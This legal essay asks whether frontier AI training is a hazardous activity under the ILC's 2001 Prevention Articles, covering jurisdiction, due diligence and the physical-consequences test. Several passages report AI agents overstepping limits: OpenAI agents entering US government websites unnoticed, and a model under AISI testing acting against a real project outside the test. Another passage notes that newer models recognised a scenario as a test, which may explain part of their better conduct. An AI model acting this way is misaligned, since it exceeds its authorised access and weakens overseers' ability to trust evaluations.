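# Does frontier AI training count as a hazardous activity under the 2001 Prevention Articles?

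## The 2001 Prevention Articles and frontier AI training

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), or Prevention Articles, are 19 proposed rules for activities that a country may lawfully carry on but that put people, property or the environment in other countries at risk. The Commission is a body of jurists that the UN General Assembly set up to codify international law and help develop it. It adopted the articles together with an explanation of each one, called the Commentary. Its members had in mind activities such as running refineries, power stations and nuclear fuel plants, and neither text mentions artificial intelligence. But the Commission chose to write a general test rather than list the covered activities, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make a list outdated.

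Whether training a very capable AI model counts as a hazardous activity under the Articles is an open legal question. If it does, the Articles call on the company's government to authorize the training in advance, base that decision on an assessment of the risks, and warn the countries that might be harmed. Whether any government is legally bound to do so is a separate question.

### Why the Commission wrote rules for lawful activities

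From 1955 the Commission worked on state responsibility, the law on what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. That law does not cover harm that occurs without a wrongful act, such as when a factory breaks no rule, everyone involved takes proper care, and an accident still poisons the river of the country downstream. Roberto Ago, the Special Rapporteur (the member who drafts and reports on a topic), wanted to keep this problem out of the project. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) recounts that Ago thought responsibility for the risks of lawful activities such as space flight and nuclear power had an entirely different basis and deserved its own study.

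The General Assembly agreed and kept asking for that study through the 1970s. The International Law Commission took it up in 1978, with Robert Quentin-Baxter as Special Rapporteur. Its *Report of the Working Group on international liability for injurious consequences* (1978) gives the Commission's reasons. Industry had once rarely been able to cause devastation beyond national borders, but modern technology had changed that. With some of this technology, any accident would probably be very large, however strict the care and however good the safety record. States had responded with separate treaties for each subject, most of which imposed absolute liability, meaning that someone pays for harm whether or not anyone was at fault.

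That description fits the fears about frontier AI fairly well. According to another passage of the same report, however, the subjects the Working Group had in view all concerned how states use their physical environment, and it is not obvious that running computations in a data centre counts as such a use.

Quentin-Baxter wanted to regulate dangerous activities without prohibiting them. His outline of 1982 and 1983 included duties to inform other states and negotiate with them, but a state that ignored those duties would not have faced a claim for that reason alone. Julio Barboza, who succeeded him in 1985, wrote 12 reports, largely on the harder problem of who should be liable for the damage. Barboza first proposed strict liability for the state, and critics replied that the activities were lawful. Developing countries objected to a presumption that the host government knows the risks of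 every activity on its territory. They had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where the American company Union Carbide controlled the plant. The same objection clearly extends to AI, since a country may host a data centre for a foreign developer whose models it cannot inspect. Scholars had more basic doubts. Boyle (1990) questioned whether the law needed a separate category of liability for lawful acts at all, and called the topic difficult and controversial even after the Commission had repeatedly narrowed it.

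The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) contained a full draft covering both prevention and compensation, including the principle that victims should not have to bear the entire loss. The Commission's *International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1997) reports that another working group reviewed almost two decades of work and found the topic's scope and content still unclear. Prevention was nearly ready, however, so the Commission made it a separate topic, appointed Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao as its Special Rapporteur, and postponed the question of liability. The Commission produced a first version of the prevention articles in 1998 and the final 19 articles in 2001, the same year it finished its articles on state responsibility. Principles on how to allocate losses followed in 2006.

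Because of the split, the Prevention Articles concern what a government should do before harm occurs, and they offer little help in deciding who pays afterwards.

### What the Articles ask of states

Under Articles 1 and 2, the Articles apply where there is a risk of significant transboundary harm, which means harm to persons, property or the environment in another State, whether or not the two States share a border. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. Either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm is enough. The latter is typical of what the Commission calls ultrahazardous activities. Article 2 defines the State of origin as the one in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place, and the State likely to be affected as the one that faces the risk.

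Under Article 3, the central provision, the State of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm and, where it cannot fully prevent it, must reduce the risk as far as it can. Articles 4 and 5 also require States to cooperate in good faith and to have domestic laws with suitable monitoring. Where a private company runs the activity, as with most frontier AI training, the government must set up and apply a regulatory framework but need not involve itself in operations.

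Article 6 requires the State of origin's prior authorization for the activity, for any major change to it, and for any change that would turn a harmless activity into a risky one. Activities already under way when a State takes on the rules also need authorization, though the operator may get time to apply. If the operator breaks the terms of the authorization, the State must respond, if necessary by withdrawing it. Article 7 requires the State to base its decision on an assessment of the harm the activity might do abroad. Operators usually prepare this assessment, but the Commission expected the government to name an authority that evaluates it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

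Articles 8 to 12 cover dealings with other states. If the assessment shows a risk, the State of origin must notify the State likely to be affected, share the technical information it has, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to allow the activity. Either side can ask for consultations, which must be genuine but give neither side a veto. If they fail, the State of origin may go ahead so long as it takes the other's interests into account. Article 10 lists considerations for the talks, including the degree of risk, the importance of the activity and the cost of prevention. Under Article 11, a state that has not been notified but has reasonable and documented grounds for concern can ask for notification. If consultations follow, it can also ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for a temporary halt. Once the activity is running, both sides must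 exchange information about it under Article 12. The remaining seven articles of the International Law Commission's text deal with informing the public, protecting national security and industrial secrets, equal treatment for foreign victims, emergencies, the relation to other rules, and disputes.

### Due diligence

Article 3 imposes a duty of due diligence: a duty to make an effort, which a state can fulfil even though harm occurs. The State of origin gives no guarantee. Pemmaraju draws the corollary that a state which took due care is not responsible for the damage that came anyway. A state can also fall short when nobody has proved any damage. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, about paper mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties towards Argentina, although it found no breach of the substantive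 ones. (Those duties came from a treaty between the two countries.)

The Commentary sets the required level of effort at what one expects of "a good Government", with a legal system and enough administrative capacity to monitor the activity. The Commission drew on the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration for the idea that a state cannot set its own standard. In that case, the United States complained that Britain had let warships for the Confederacy leave its ports. Britain argued for the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States argued for diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the subject. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and criticized the British case for overlooking a state's obligation to amend its laws when they are too weak. By that reasoning, a government that hosts AI developers could not excuse itself by saying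 that its laws give it no power to inspect them.

The required care rises with the hazard, so ultrahazardous activities call for much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement than ordinary ones. A rich State with a developed administration is also held to a higher standard than a poor one. Besson (2023), in *Due diligence in international law*, adds knowledge of the risk and control over its source to the factors that change the standard. The standard also changes over time, because a government has to keep up with the technology, and a precaution that was adequate when it was adopted may become inadequate. The State of origin does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but it has to find out which activities carry a risk rather than wait to be told. The duty can also require precautions before the science is certain.

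This standard is hard to apply to AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 in which two directors of the British government's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always behaves the way its makers want. The lack of such a safeguard does not seem enough to clear a government of fault, because due diligence applies to the decision to permit an activity as well as to the safeguards on it. The Commission assumed that a state which refuses authorization will stop the activity. A careful government would weigh the lack of a reliable method before granting permission.

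### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at or near the highest level of capability of its day. It begins with pre-training. The model is a neural network, essentially an enormous collection of adjustable numbers. It predicts what comes next in stretches of text, code or images, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. After trillions of words, and weeks or months in data centres full of specialized chips, the model has broad knowledge and skills. Developers measure training compute by the number of arithmetic operations, often written FLOP. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* suggests a range of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations for the most powerful systems.

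The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers use the same method to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Much of a model's ability to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, comes from this stage. A model may therefore be much more dangerous after reinforcement learning than after pre-training.

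Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with this file and suitable computers can run the model, and copying the file is no harder than copying any other very large file. Developers run capability evaluations to test what the model can do, including whether it could help someone culture a pathogen or break into a network. They often test unfinished versions during training too.

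Developers usually give a model to their own staff before releasing it to the public, and this internal deployment has become large. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September 2026 at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity, and that Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development led by AI at 26 percent. The company may then sell access to the model on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and cut users off, or publish the weights, which no one can recall.

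### How a model might harm people abroad

The most familiar route to cross-border harm is misuse, where someone in one country uses a model from another to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* gives the simpler example of an agent that can write and run code, and so can also help build malware. Because such agents work online, the damage crosses borders easily.

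Loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop, could cause harm that nobody intended. A small incident gives some idea of how it could start. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US securities regulator some months earlier, and that the company had not noticed. The incident fell far short of loss of control, and everyone involved was in the same country, but agents could reach a foreign government's websites in the same way. At worst, loss of control could lead to human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, take that possibility seriously while granting that there is no scientific consensus on its probability.

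Models might also cause harm through persuasion, for instance by flooding another country's elections with disinformation, or through economic disruption, if they put large numbers of people out of work. Both harms could be very large, but they are the hardest to fit into the Articles, because the Commission meant the requirement of physical consequences to exclude harm from economic and social policy.

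At least some of this harm will almost certainly fall abroad. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that transboundary harm is built into AI's global supply chains and will probably grow more frequent and severe.

### The test in Article 1, and whether international law prohibits AI training

An activity comes within the Prevention Articles if it meets four criteria:

1. International law does not prohibit it.
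2. It takes place, or someone plans it, in a state's territory or otherwise under a state's jurisdiction or control.
3. It involves a risk of significant transboundary harm.
4. The harm would come about through the physical consequences of the activity.

Linking training to a state is seldom difficult, because data centres have a physical location and the Commission treated territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. Where several states have jurisdiction at once, each must comply. The serious argument is about risk and physical consequences.

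The requirement that the activity be lawful is meant to keep the Articles separate from the law of state responsibility, which already deals with prohibited conduct. It also allows the State likely to be affected to insist on precautions without having to show that the activity is illegal.

No general rule of international law prohibits the training of AI models, however capable. The strongest advocates of a prohibition implicitly acknowledge this by calling for one. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) calls on governments to enact a ban. Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and the right to life, and they acknowledge that no legal framework for the existential threat exists yet. Governments are at an even earlier stage. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's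 Office, records Andy Burnham urging nations on 30 November 2026 to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that any such guardrails would need the support of the United States and China.

International law prohibits some conduct involving AI. A state may not use AI agents to violate another state's sovereignty or interfere coercively in its affairs, as Just Security points out, and a state that trained a model for a biological weapons programme would breach the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. These rules concern particular uses and purposes, and an ordinary commercial training run breaks none of them, so it meets the first criterion.

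According to the Commentary, a state that invokes the Articles against a training run may still claim later that the run was prohibited all along. If the State of origin neglects its duty of prevention, it may be responsible for that neglect, but the training run does not become a prohibited activity as a result. The 1996 working group explained that conduct prohibited by an existing or future rule falls under the law of state responsibility. A treaty ban of the kind Miotti wants would therefore take the training it outlawed outside the Prevention Articles for the states that joined the treaty.

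## Which activity is classified: training, testing, release or export

Article 1 applies to "activities", and a company that builds a frontier model carries out several. It trains the model, tests it, lets its own staff use it, sells access to customers and sometimes sends the weights abroad. Which state has to act, and when, depends on which of these counts as the activity. If it is training, the duty falls on the state that hosts the data centre, before anyone knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. If it is running the finished model, much of the duty falls on the state where the model runs, even if that state had no part in making it.

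### The State of origin at each stage

For training, the State of origin is the State where the data centre is located. If a company splits one run between data centres in two countries, both qualify. It is harder to say where the harm would cross a border. Pre-training is computation inside a data centre, and a company that deleted the weights at the end would have sent almost nothing abroad. Harm could cross a border during the run if foreign thieves copied the weights, or if the model used tools with internet access during reinforcement learning. Otherwise, any harm comes later, when someone runs the model.

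A model begins to act during testing and internal deployment, and if it has internet access it can cause harm abroad before any release. In July 2026, an Anthropic model that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing acted against a real software project outside the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off.

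Britain would be the State of origin for a test that its own institute ran on its territory. If the model ran on servers in another country, that country would also be a State of origin. More often, the developer tests and runs the model on its own or rented servers without government involvement, and the State of origin is the one where those servers are. In all these cases, harm crosses the border through the network connection, which the operator can close.

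When a company sells access to foreign users, the model stays on the company's servers, and only requests, answers and an agent's commands cross the border. The State of origin is again the state where the servers are. But a company may send each request to whichever data centre has spare capacity, so the State of origin for a given customer's use could change from hour to hour.

Hosted access nevertheless fits the Articles better than training does, because it is ongoing. The Commentary extends the Articles to activities that were safe when they began, giving the example of a reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. New scientific knowledge can have the same effect if it reveals a weakness in a structure that everyone had thought sound. If researchers discovered that a model released a year earlier could help someone culture a pathogen, continuing to serve the unchanged model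 would become an activity involving risk. The State of origin could order the company to stop serving it, but could not stop a training run that had already ended.

Once a company exports the weights, the recipient can run the model on its own computers, and the recipient's state is then the State of origin for that operation. It is less clear what activity the exporting state is hosting, since sending a file is brief and damages nothing. Publishing the weights for anyone to download is a form of export with no particular destination.

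### A company from A, a data centre in B, users in C

Suppose a company from state A trains a model in a data centre in state B and then serves users in state C from the same building. B is a State of origin because the data centre is on its territory. The International Law Commission made an exception to this territorial rule where international law limits a state's authority over its own territory. For example, when a foreign ship passes innocently through a coastal state's waters, the flag State has to comply with the Articles instead of the coastal state. States have accepted no such general limit for foreign-owned data centres, so B cannot pass its duties to A on the ground that the company is foreign.

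Whether A is also a State of origin depends on the word "jurisdiction". The Commentary extends it beyond territory to any activity over which international law authorizes a state to exercise its authority. International law generally lets a state regulate what its own companies do abroad, so A could require this company to get permission before training anywhere. That seems enough to make A a State of origin. The Commission reserved the word "control" for a state that holds power in fact without a legal right to it, as South Africa did when it continued to administer Namibia, so the term does not cover a company running its machines abroad, even if its engineers direct the whole run from A.

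Article 2 covers activities that "are planned or are carried out" in a state. The word "planned" is probably there to cover activities that have not started yet, because without it the Articles would not apply at the only time when prior authorization is possible. Read literally, it also covers a training run that a company designs at its headquarters in A, but that is less likely to be its purpose.

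If both A and B have jurisdiction, the Commentary's instructions seem to conflict. The territorial state prevails when jurisdictions compete, yet states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply, jointly where appropriate. The most natural way to reconcile these rules is to apply territorial priority only when the states give contradictory orders. If A permits the run and B, the territorial state, forbids it, B's refusal stands. If B doesn't object, A must still do what it can. Joint compliance would make good sense here, because A can compel the company's managers to hand over test results and B can cut off the power. B might be unable to judge the risk alone, which was the developing countries' complaint after Bhopal.

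C is a State likely to be affected, so far as harm falls on its own people. If a user in C sends an agent to attack a hospital in State D, C may also be a State of origin, because the user acts from its territory. If the company moves the model to servers in C, damage to people in C no longer crosses a border, unless one traces it to the training in B. Moving the servers could therefore give C a duty to notify other States instead of a right to be notified, even if users saw no difference.

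The Commission wanted to distinguish clearly between the state that conducts the activity and the state that suffers from it. With AI, a single state can easily be both. If a model in state B causes harm in state A, the harm is transboundary from B's point of view, even though A could have regulated the company but let it go ahead.

### Why the Articles cover activities and not products

Export is the hardest stage to classify because a file of weights looks more like a product than an activity. The procedure in the Articles depends on there being an operator whom a government can inspect, license and order to stop. The treaties the Commission cited as examples mostly list installations and sites, such as refineries and waste incinerators, but the one on civil liability for environmental damage also lists dangerous substances.

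The choice of activity can determine whether harm is transboundary. Suppose a factory in one country makes a pesticide, and farmers in another spray it and poison their workers. The spraying causes no transboundary harm, because the poisoning happens in the same country. The harm crosses a border only if "the activity" means the manufacture or export, and one must then show that the poisoning is a consequence of making or selling the pesticide. The Commentary requires the consequence to arise out of the activity's very nature. A leak from the factory into a shared river would clearly meet that requirement, but poisoning from a customer's careless spraying probably would not.

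States regulate traded hazards through separate treaties. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides, each party declares whether it will accept imports of the substances on a common list, and exporting parties must ensure that their exporters comply with those decisions. A party that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home must also notify the importing country before exporting it. The Basel Convention of 1989, on hazardous waste, is stricter. The exporting state may not let a shipment begin until the importing state has consented in writing, and it must refuse if it has reason to believe the recipient will not manage the waste soundly. If the shipment cannot be completed as agreed and no alternative is found, the exporting state must ensure that the exporter takes the waste back.

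Both treaties let the importing state refuse an import, a power the Prevention Articles do not give to a State likely to be affected. Neither treaty covers AI models. A similar treaty for model weights would protect the importing country by requiring its consent, but an agent running there could do damage in any other country. Publicly released weights would also be difficult to cover, because there is no importing state whose consent an exporter could seek and nobody can take back a copied file.

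A model running abroad could be classified as a consequence of its training or as a new activity. The argument for calling it new is that somebody else decides to run the model, on other machines and for other purposes, under a government that can regulate it. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot misinforms patients, the firm's liability at home is relatively clear, but the American developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. Because the firm and its patients are in the same country, the Articles would apply to this harm only if the United States counted as a State of origin.

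On the other hand, companies train models so that someone will run them, and any dangerous abilities that training produced are already in the model file when it is released or exported. Several courts have recently decided a similar question about oil, gas and coal.

### Exported fossil fuels

Most of the carbon dioxide from an oil field is emitted where customers burn the oil, often in other countries. When Surrey County Council in England let a developer expand a well site, it counted only the emissions from the site. In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held by three to two that this was unlawful, because the law required an assessment of the project's direct and indirect effects. The parties agreed that the oil would inevitably be burned and that an established method could estimate the emissions. On those facts, the majority reasoned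 that the burning was an effect of the extraction, wherever it happened. Refining the oil first made no difference, because it did not alter the oil's basic nature or intended use.

A lower court had worried that the same logic would make a steelworks assess the emissions of every car and aircraft built with its steel. The majority replied that steel has many possible uses, so a planner might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate is possible.

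The same issue then came up in Norway, a large exporter. The EFTA Court, which interprets European market rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, advised in *The Norwegian State v Greenpeace Nordic, Nature and Youth Norway* (2025) that emissions from petroleum sold to third parties are effects of the extraction project. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Norway, in *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), agreed unanimously that the ministry must assess these emissions before it approves a field. By six votes to five it added that the ministry must consider them together with emissions from the other existing and approved projects on the Norwegian shelf, and it declared three approvals invalid. *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields In Landmark Climate Ruling* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the ministry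 has to reassess the permits, but the fields need not shut down.

A ruling on an earlier stage of Norwegian oil production is a closer analogy to AI training. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights examined licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea, including ten that the holders later gave up. The court accepted that exploration does not always lead to extraction. But extraction in Norway cannot happen without prior exploration, and the court held that the need for further permits did not break the chain of causation. It also held that a state must assess a petroleum project's emissions, including those from burning the petroleum abroad, before authorizing production. It found no violation because Norway could still repair the gaps in its assessment at the production stage.

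Training relates to deployment in much the same way. A company may shelve a finished model, and a government may require a further permit before release, but nobody can deploy a model before it is trained. The ruling also suggests that a government could postpone the full assessment until the company wants to release the model. That is risky with AI. An exploration licence does not produce oil to burn, but a developer can use a model internally, or lose control of a test, well before anyone decides about release.

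These courts were applying laws on environmental assessment and a European human rights treaty, whereas the International Court of Justice addressed the duties of all states in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to the climate law scholars van Asselt and Rao, some states wanted the Court to consider only activities that emit greenhouse gases directly, but it declined and included both production and consumption. The Court found that a state which fails to take appropriate action against emissions may commit an internationally wrongful act, and it expressly mentioned fossil fuel production and exploration licences. It also expected impact assessments to cover possible downstream effects. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) discusses another part of the opinion, on harm to which many states and companies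 contribute. Each state must take its own preventive measures and cannot excuse itself by pointing to the others.

If the same approach applied to AI, running a model abroad would be a new activity with its own State of origin, and the State where the model was trained would still have to consider foreseeable foreign use when it authorized the training. Nothing in the Articles rules this out, since they do not limit a harm to one State of origin and expressly allow for several where jurisdiction is concurrent.

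The comparison with oil is limited because nobody in the fossil fuel cases doubted that an oil field needs government approval. The parties disputed what the authority had to consider before deciding. With AI, the main question is whether the activity needs approval at all, so the cases are better evidence of what an assessment should contain than of whether training falls under Article 1.

More basically, burning oil always releases carbon dioxide, in an amount that can be estimated in advance. It is nearly as certain that a company will run a model it has paid to train, but most uses of a model harm nobody. In that respect a model is more like the steel in *Finch* than the oil. A foreign company that trains the weights further may also end up with something quite unlike what it received, whereas refining does not change oil that much. The Norwegian court could tell the ministry to measure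 emissions by their effect on global warming, without tracing the particular consequences of that warming, but no comparable measure exists for the danger that a model adds.

This uncertainty matters less under the Prevention Articles than it would have in *Finch*. The majority in *Finch* relied on the certainty that the oil would be burned, whereas Article 2 of the Prevention Articles also covers a low probability of disastrous harm. A government therefore cannot leave foreign use out of its assessment merely because most of that use will be harmless.

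Lord Sales, dissenting in *Finch*, thought it constitutionally wrong for a county council to act on its own views about downstream emissions, which central governments deal with as national policy. That objection has little force against the Prevention Articles, which are addressed to states. His other objection, which is stronger here, was that the law referred to effects "of the project", which on a natural reading did not include whatever buyers did with the oil. Article 1 likewise refers to the physical consequences of the activity itself, and a government that wanted to disclaim responsibility for foreign use of its companies' models would surely rely on that wording.

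Australia's highest court reached a similar result on narrower grounds. *Australia's High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* (Drugmand, 2026) describes a mine expansion that would add 870 million metric tons of carbon pollution, 98 percent of it from burning the exported coal. The judges held by three to two that the approval was invalid because a planning commission had not considered, as a statute required, whether to attach conditions to minimize emissions. Lawyers quoted in Law360 Australia's *High Court Emission Ruling's Narrow Focus May Blunt Impact* think this basis could limit the ruling's wider effect. Even so, the ruling suggests a modest role for a state that exports model weights. The state can set the terms of export even though it cannot supervise every foreign user.

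### Whether the hazard arises in training or in deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question the assumption made so far that training creates a hazard for others to release. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the sender is marketing a product or running a fraud. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, in measures such as email filters and better-protected software. On this view, a government should classify particular deployments, and the State of origin would usually be the State where someone uses the model.

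The Commentary offers them some support. The Commission chose not to list hazardous activities partly because risk depends mainly on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation. The same model may be harmless as a translator and dangerous as an agent with access to a power company's network. But the Commission made an exception for certain ultrahazardous activities, such as those in the nuclear field, where the danger depends less on these details. Anyone who thinks frontier training is ultrahazardous in this sense can accept the general point but deny that it applies to training.

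There is also evidence that training choices change how dangerous a model is. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent as a result. That drop is much smaller than the rise from the model's predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

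Those figures can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a developer cannot remove the danger without removing the skill that makes a model useful, so somebody has to manage it downstream. But the rise from 33 percent came from developing the new model, before any customer had used it. If a rule applied only from deployment, the state that hosted this work would have no duty to ask how large the increase would be.

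The July 2026 incident is similarly mixed. The institute chose to connect the model to the internet, which suggests that the hazard arose from how people used it. However, newer Claude models misbehaved less often when the institute replayed the same scenario, which points to training. The newer models' output also described the scenario as a test more often, so part of the improvement may reflect that rather than better conduct.

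The importance of training to the classification probably depends on who holds the model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for a hosted model, because the state where the servers are located can still require filters and other safeguards after training has finished. It is weaker for a model whose weights are public, since anyone who runs a copy can leave out the company's filters. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Other governments can still regulate the people who run copies on their territory, but a government that wanted to limit what those copies could do had to act before that date.

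## Whether harm from AI counts as a physical consequence

The Prevention Articles apply only if the harm would come about through the activity's physical consequences, whichever stage of a model's life a government treats as the activity. A refinery meets this requirement because a leak or a fire is a physical event. A model produces text, code and commands to other software. People could die as a result, but the model's output crosses the border as information, which has no effect until a person or a machine acts on it. Of the four criteria in Article 1, frontier AI is most likely to fail this one.

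### Why the Commission required physical consequences

The International Law Commission required physical consequences in order to exclude harm from state policies in monetary, socio-economic and similar fields. In paragraph 16 of its commentary on Article 1, it explained that it wanted a topic of manageable size and thought this requirement was the most effective way to limit it. Such policies often harm people in other countries. If a large country's central bank raises interest rates, investors move money there, other currencies lose value, and foreign companies with debts in the stronger currency may go bankrupt. If the Articles covered such harm, finance ministries would have to assess the foreign effects of every budget and notify much of the world.

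The activity must have a physical consequence across the border, and that consequence must result in significant harm. The harm can be partly economic, since the Commission included effects on industry and agriculture. An older settlement covered economic losses that followed from a physical event. *Duties Owed* (Walton, 2017) reports that the United States agreed in 1955 to pay Japan for the damage that American nuclear tests in the Pacific had done to people, fish and the Japanese fish market.

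Paragraph 17 is more demanding. The Commission wrote that a physical link must connect the activity with its effects abroad, and that the consequence must arise out of the activity's "very nature". It concluded that the activity must itself have a physical quality, and that the consequences must flow from that quality. The smelter at Trail in Canada, the subject of an arbitration that ended in 1941, meets these conditions. Smelting released sulphur dioxide, and the wind carried the gas into the United States, where it damaged trees. The damage followed from the release without any further human decision.

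The Commission did not explain why the activity itself needs a physical quality. A likely reason is that looking only at the final injury would bring economic policy back within the scope of the Articles. If a government bans grain exports, people in a country that depends on the grain may starve. Their starvation would be a physical harm, but it would result from a trade decision.

A data centre clearly has a physical quality. It uses electricity, gives off heat and may take cooling water from a river that flows into another country. If its water use or the emissions from its power supply did significant harm there, that harm would satisfy even paragraph 17. But the Articles would then apply to the data centre as they apply to any large industrial plant, whether its machines trained a frontier model or streamed films. The government would have to assess the water use and the emissions but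 not what the model can do, because a model's dangerous abilities do not flow from the heat or the water.

### How the requirement developed

The 1978 working group had in mind states' use of their physical environment, but the Commission's members soon disagreed about how far the topic should extend. Walton quotes a 1986 account of the debate by Daniel Magraw, an American lawyer. Some members wanted to include restrictive economic policies and monetary activities, and others wanted medical and biological research. Their opponents objected to covering harm from newspaper articles, currency devaluations and legitimate competition in industry or farming. Of these examples, the newspaper article is the closest to a chatbot, because it carries information across a border and any harm depends on what readers do with it.

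Later writers cite a sentence from Quentin-Baxter's 1983 report in favour of a wide rule. He wrote that there had never been an intention to reduce the topic to ecological questions, or to any other subcategory of activities "involving the physical uses of territory". Walton rightly quotes this to show that the law on transboundary harm is not only about the environment, but it does not show that the law covers harm without a physical cause. Quentin-Baxter was refusing to narrow the topic to one kind of physical use, and in the same paragraph he noted a general expectation that the topic would include all physical uses of territory with adverse physical effects abroad.

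By 1996, when Barboza chaired the working group that produced a full draft, Article 1 included the phrase "through their physical consequences". The group put square brackets, which mark provisional text, around a proposal to cover activities that carry no foreseeable risk but cause harm anyway, but not around the physical requirement. The International Law Commission published the group's explanation, which is almost the same as paragraphs 16 and 17 of the final Commentary but contains two additional phrases. It said the consequence had to arise from the activity "in response to a natural law" and flow from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision".

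The International Law Commission (1998) kept both phrases when it adopted its first version of the prevention articles, with Rao as Special Rapporteur. The 2001 Commentary does not include them, but the rest of the passage is nearly unchanged.

The deleted words would have made the Articles harder to apply to AI. The phrase about natural laws fits the spread of a virus through a population but not a voter's belief in a false story, and the phrase about an intervening decision would have excluded at least some misuse. Someone who wants the Articles to cover AI can therefore argue that the Commission removed an obstacle. However, the deletion is weak evidence that the Commission had changed its mind, because it gave no reason in the Commentary for dropping the phrases. It may have thought them redundant, since it kept an example about stockpiled weapons that makes much the same point.

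There is better evidence that the word "physical" was meant to exclude something. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer 2024) quotes comments that the Dutch government sent to the Commission in 2000. The Dutch accepted the wish to keep the topic manageable but doubted whether "physical" was broad enough, and the Commission kept the word.

### Stockpiled weapons

The Commission illustrated paragraph 17 with the example of stockpiled weapons. Stockpiling weapons does not entail that anyone will use them in a war, so war damage is not a consequence of the stockpiling. But the materials are explosive or incendiary, so storing them carries an inherent risk of a disastrous accident. That risk brings a weapons depot near a border under the Articles.

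Misuse of AI looks like the war in this example, and loss of control looks like the explosion. If a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen, the harm depends on the terrorist's decision, just as war damage depends on a government's decision to fight. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign power network without being told to attack anything, no person has decided to cause the harm, and the danger comes from how the developer built the agent. By this analogy, the Articles would cover loss of control but not misuse.

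The analogy is weaker for misuse than it looks. The 1996 text referred to an intervening *policy* decision, which describes a government going to war but not a criminal asking a chatbot for help. The Commission could also leave war out because international law has separate rules on the use of force between states. Those rules mostly do not apply to a private person who misuses a commercial product.

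A closer comparison might be a thief who steals a shell from the depot and blows up a building across the border. The Commentary does not discuss this case. The explosion depends on the thief's decision, but it would be strange if the government's duty to prevent accidental explosions did not also require it to keep the depot locked. A developer that lets thieves copy its model weights, or offers a model that readily helps with pathogens, is in a position similar to that of a depot operator who leaves the door unlocked. The comparison is imperfect because the shell does its damage through its own explosive force, while the model only tells an attacker what to do.

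A state has sometimes been responsible under international law for failing to stop a private supplier whose customer then caused damage. In the *Alabama* case, Britain let ships leave that Confederate crews then used to cause the damage. But the Commission used the case to decide how much care a state owes, not which activities the Articles cover. Britain's duty also came from the law on neutral states in wartime.

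Kreuzer argues more generally that states have to guard against abstract risks, including ones whose causal path nobody can yet trace, because a duty of vigilance, or a duty to find out which activities are dangerous, would make little sense if it began only once a particular danger was known. In computing, these risks include the unpredictable behaviour of criminals. Kreuzer accepts that the duty does not cover far-fetched scenarios and requires less effort against remote ones. If this is right, a criminal's choice does not automatically put misuse outside a state's duty of prevention, but paragraph 17 still requires a physical link.

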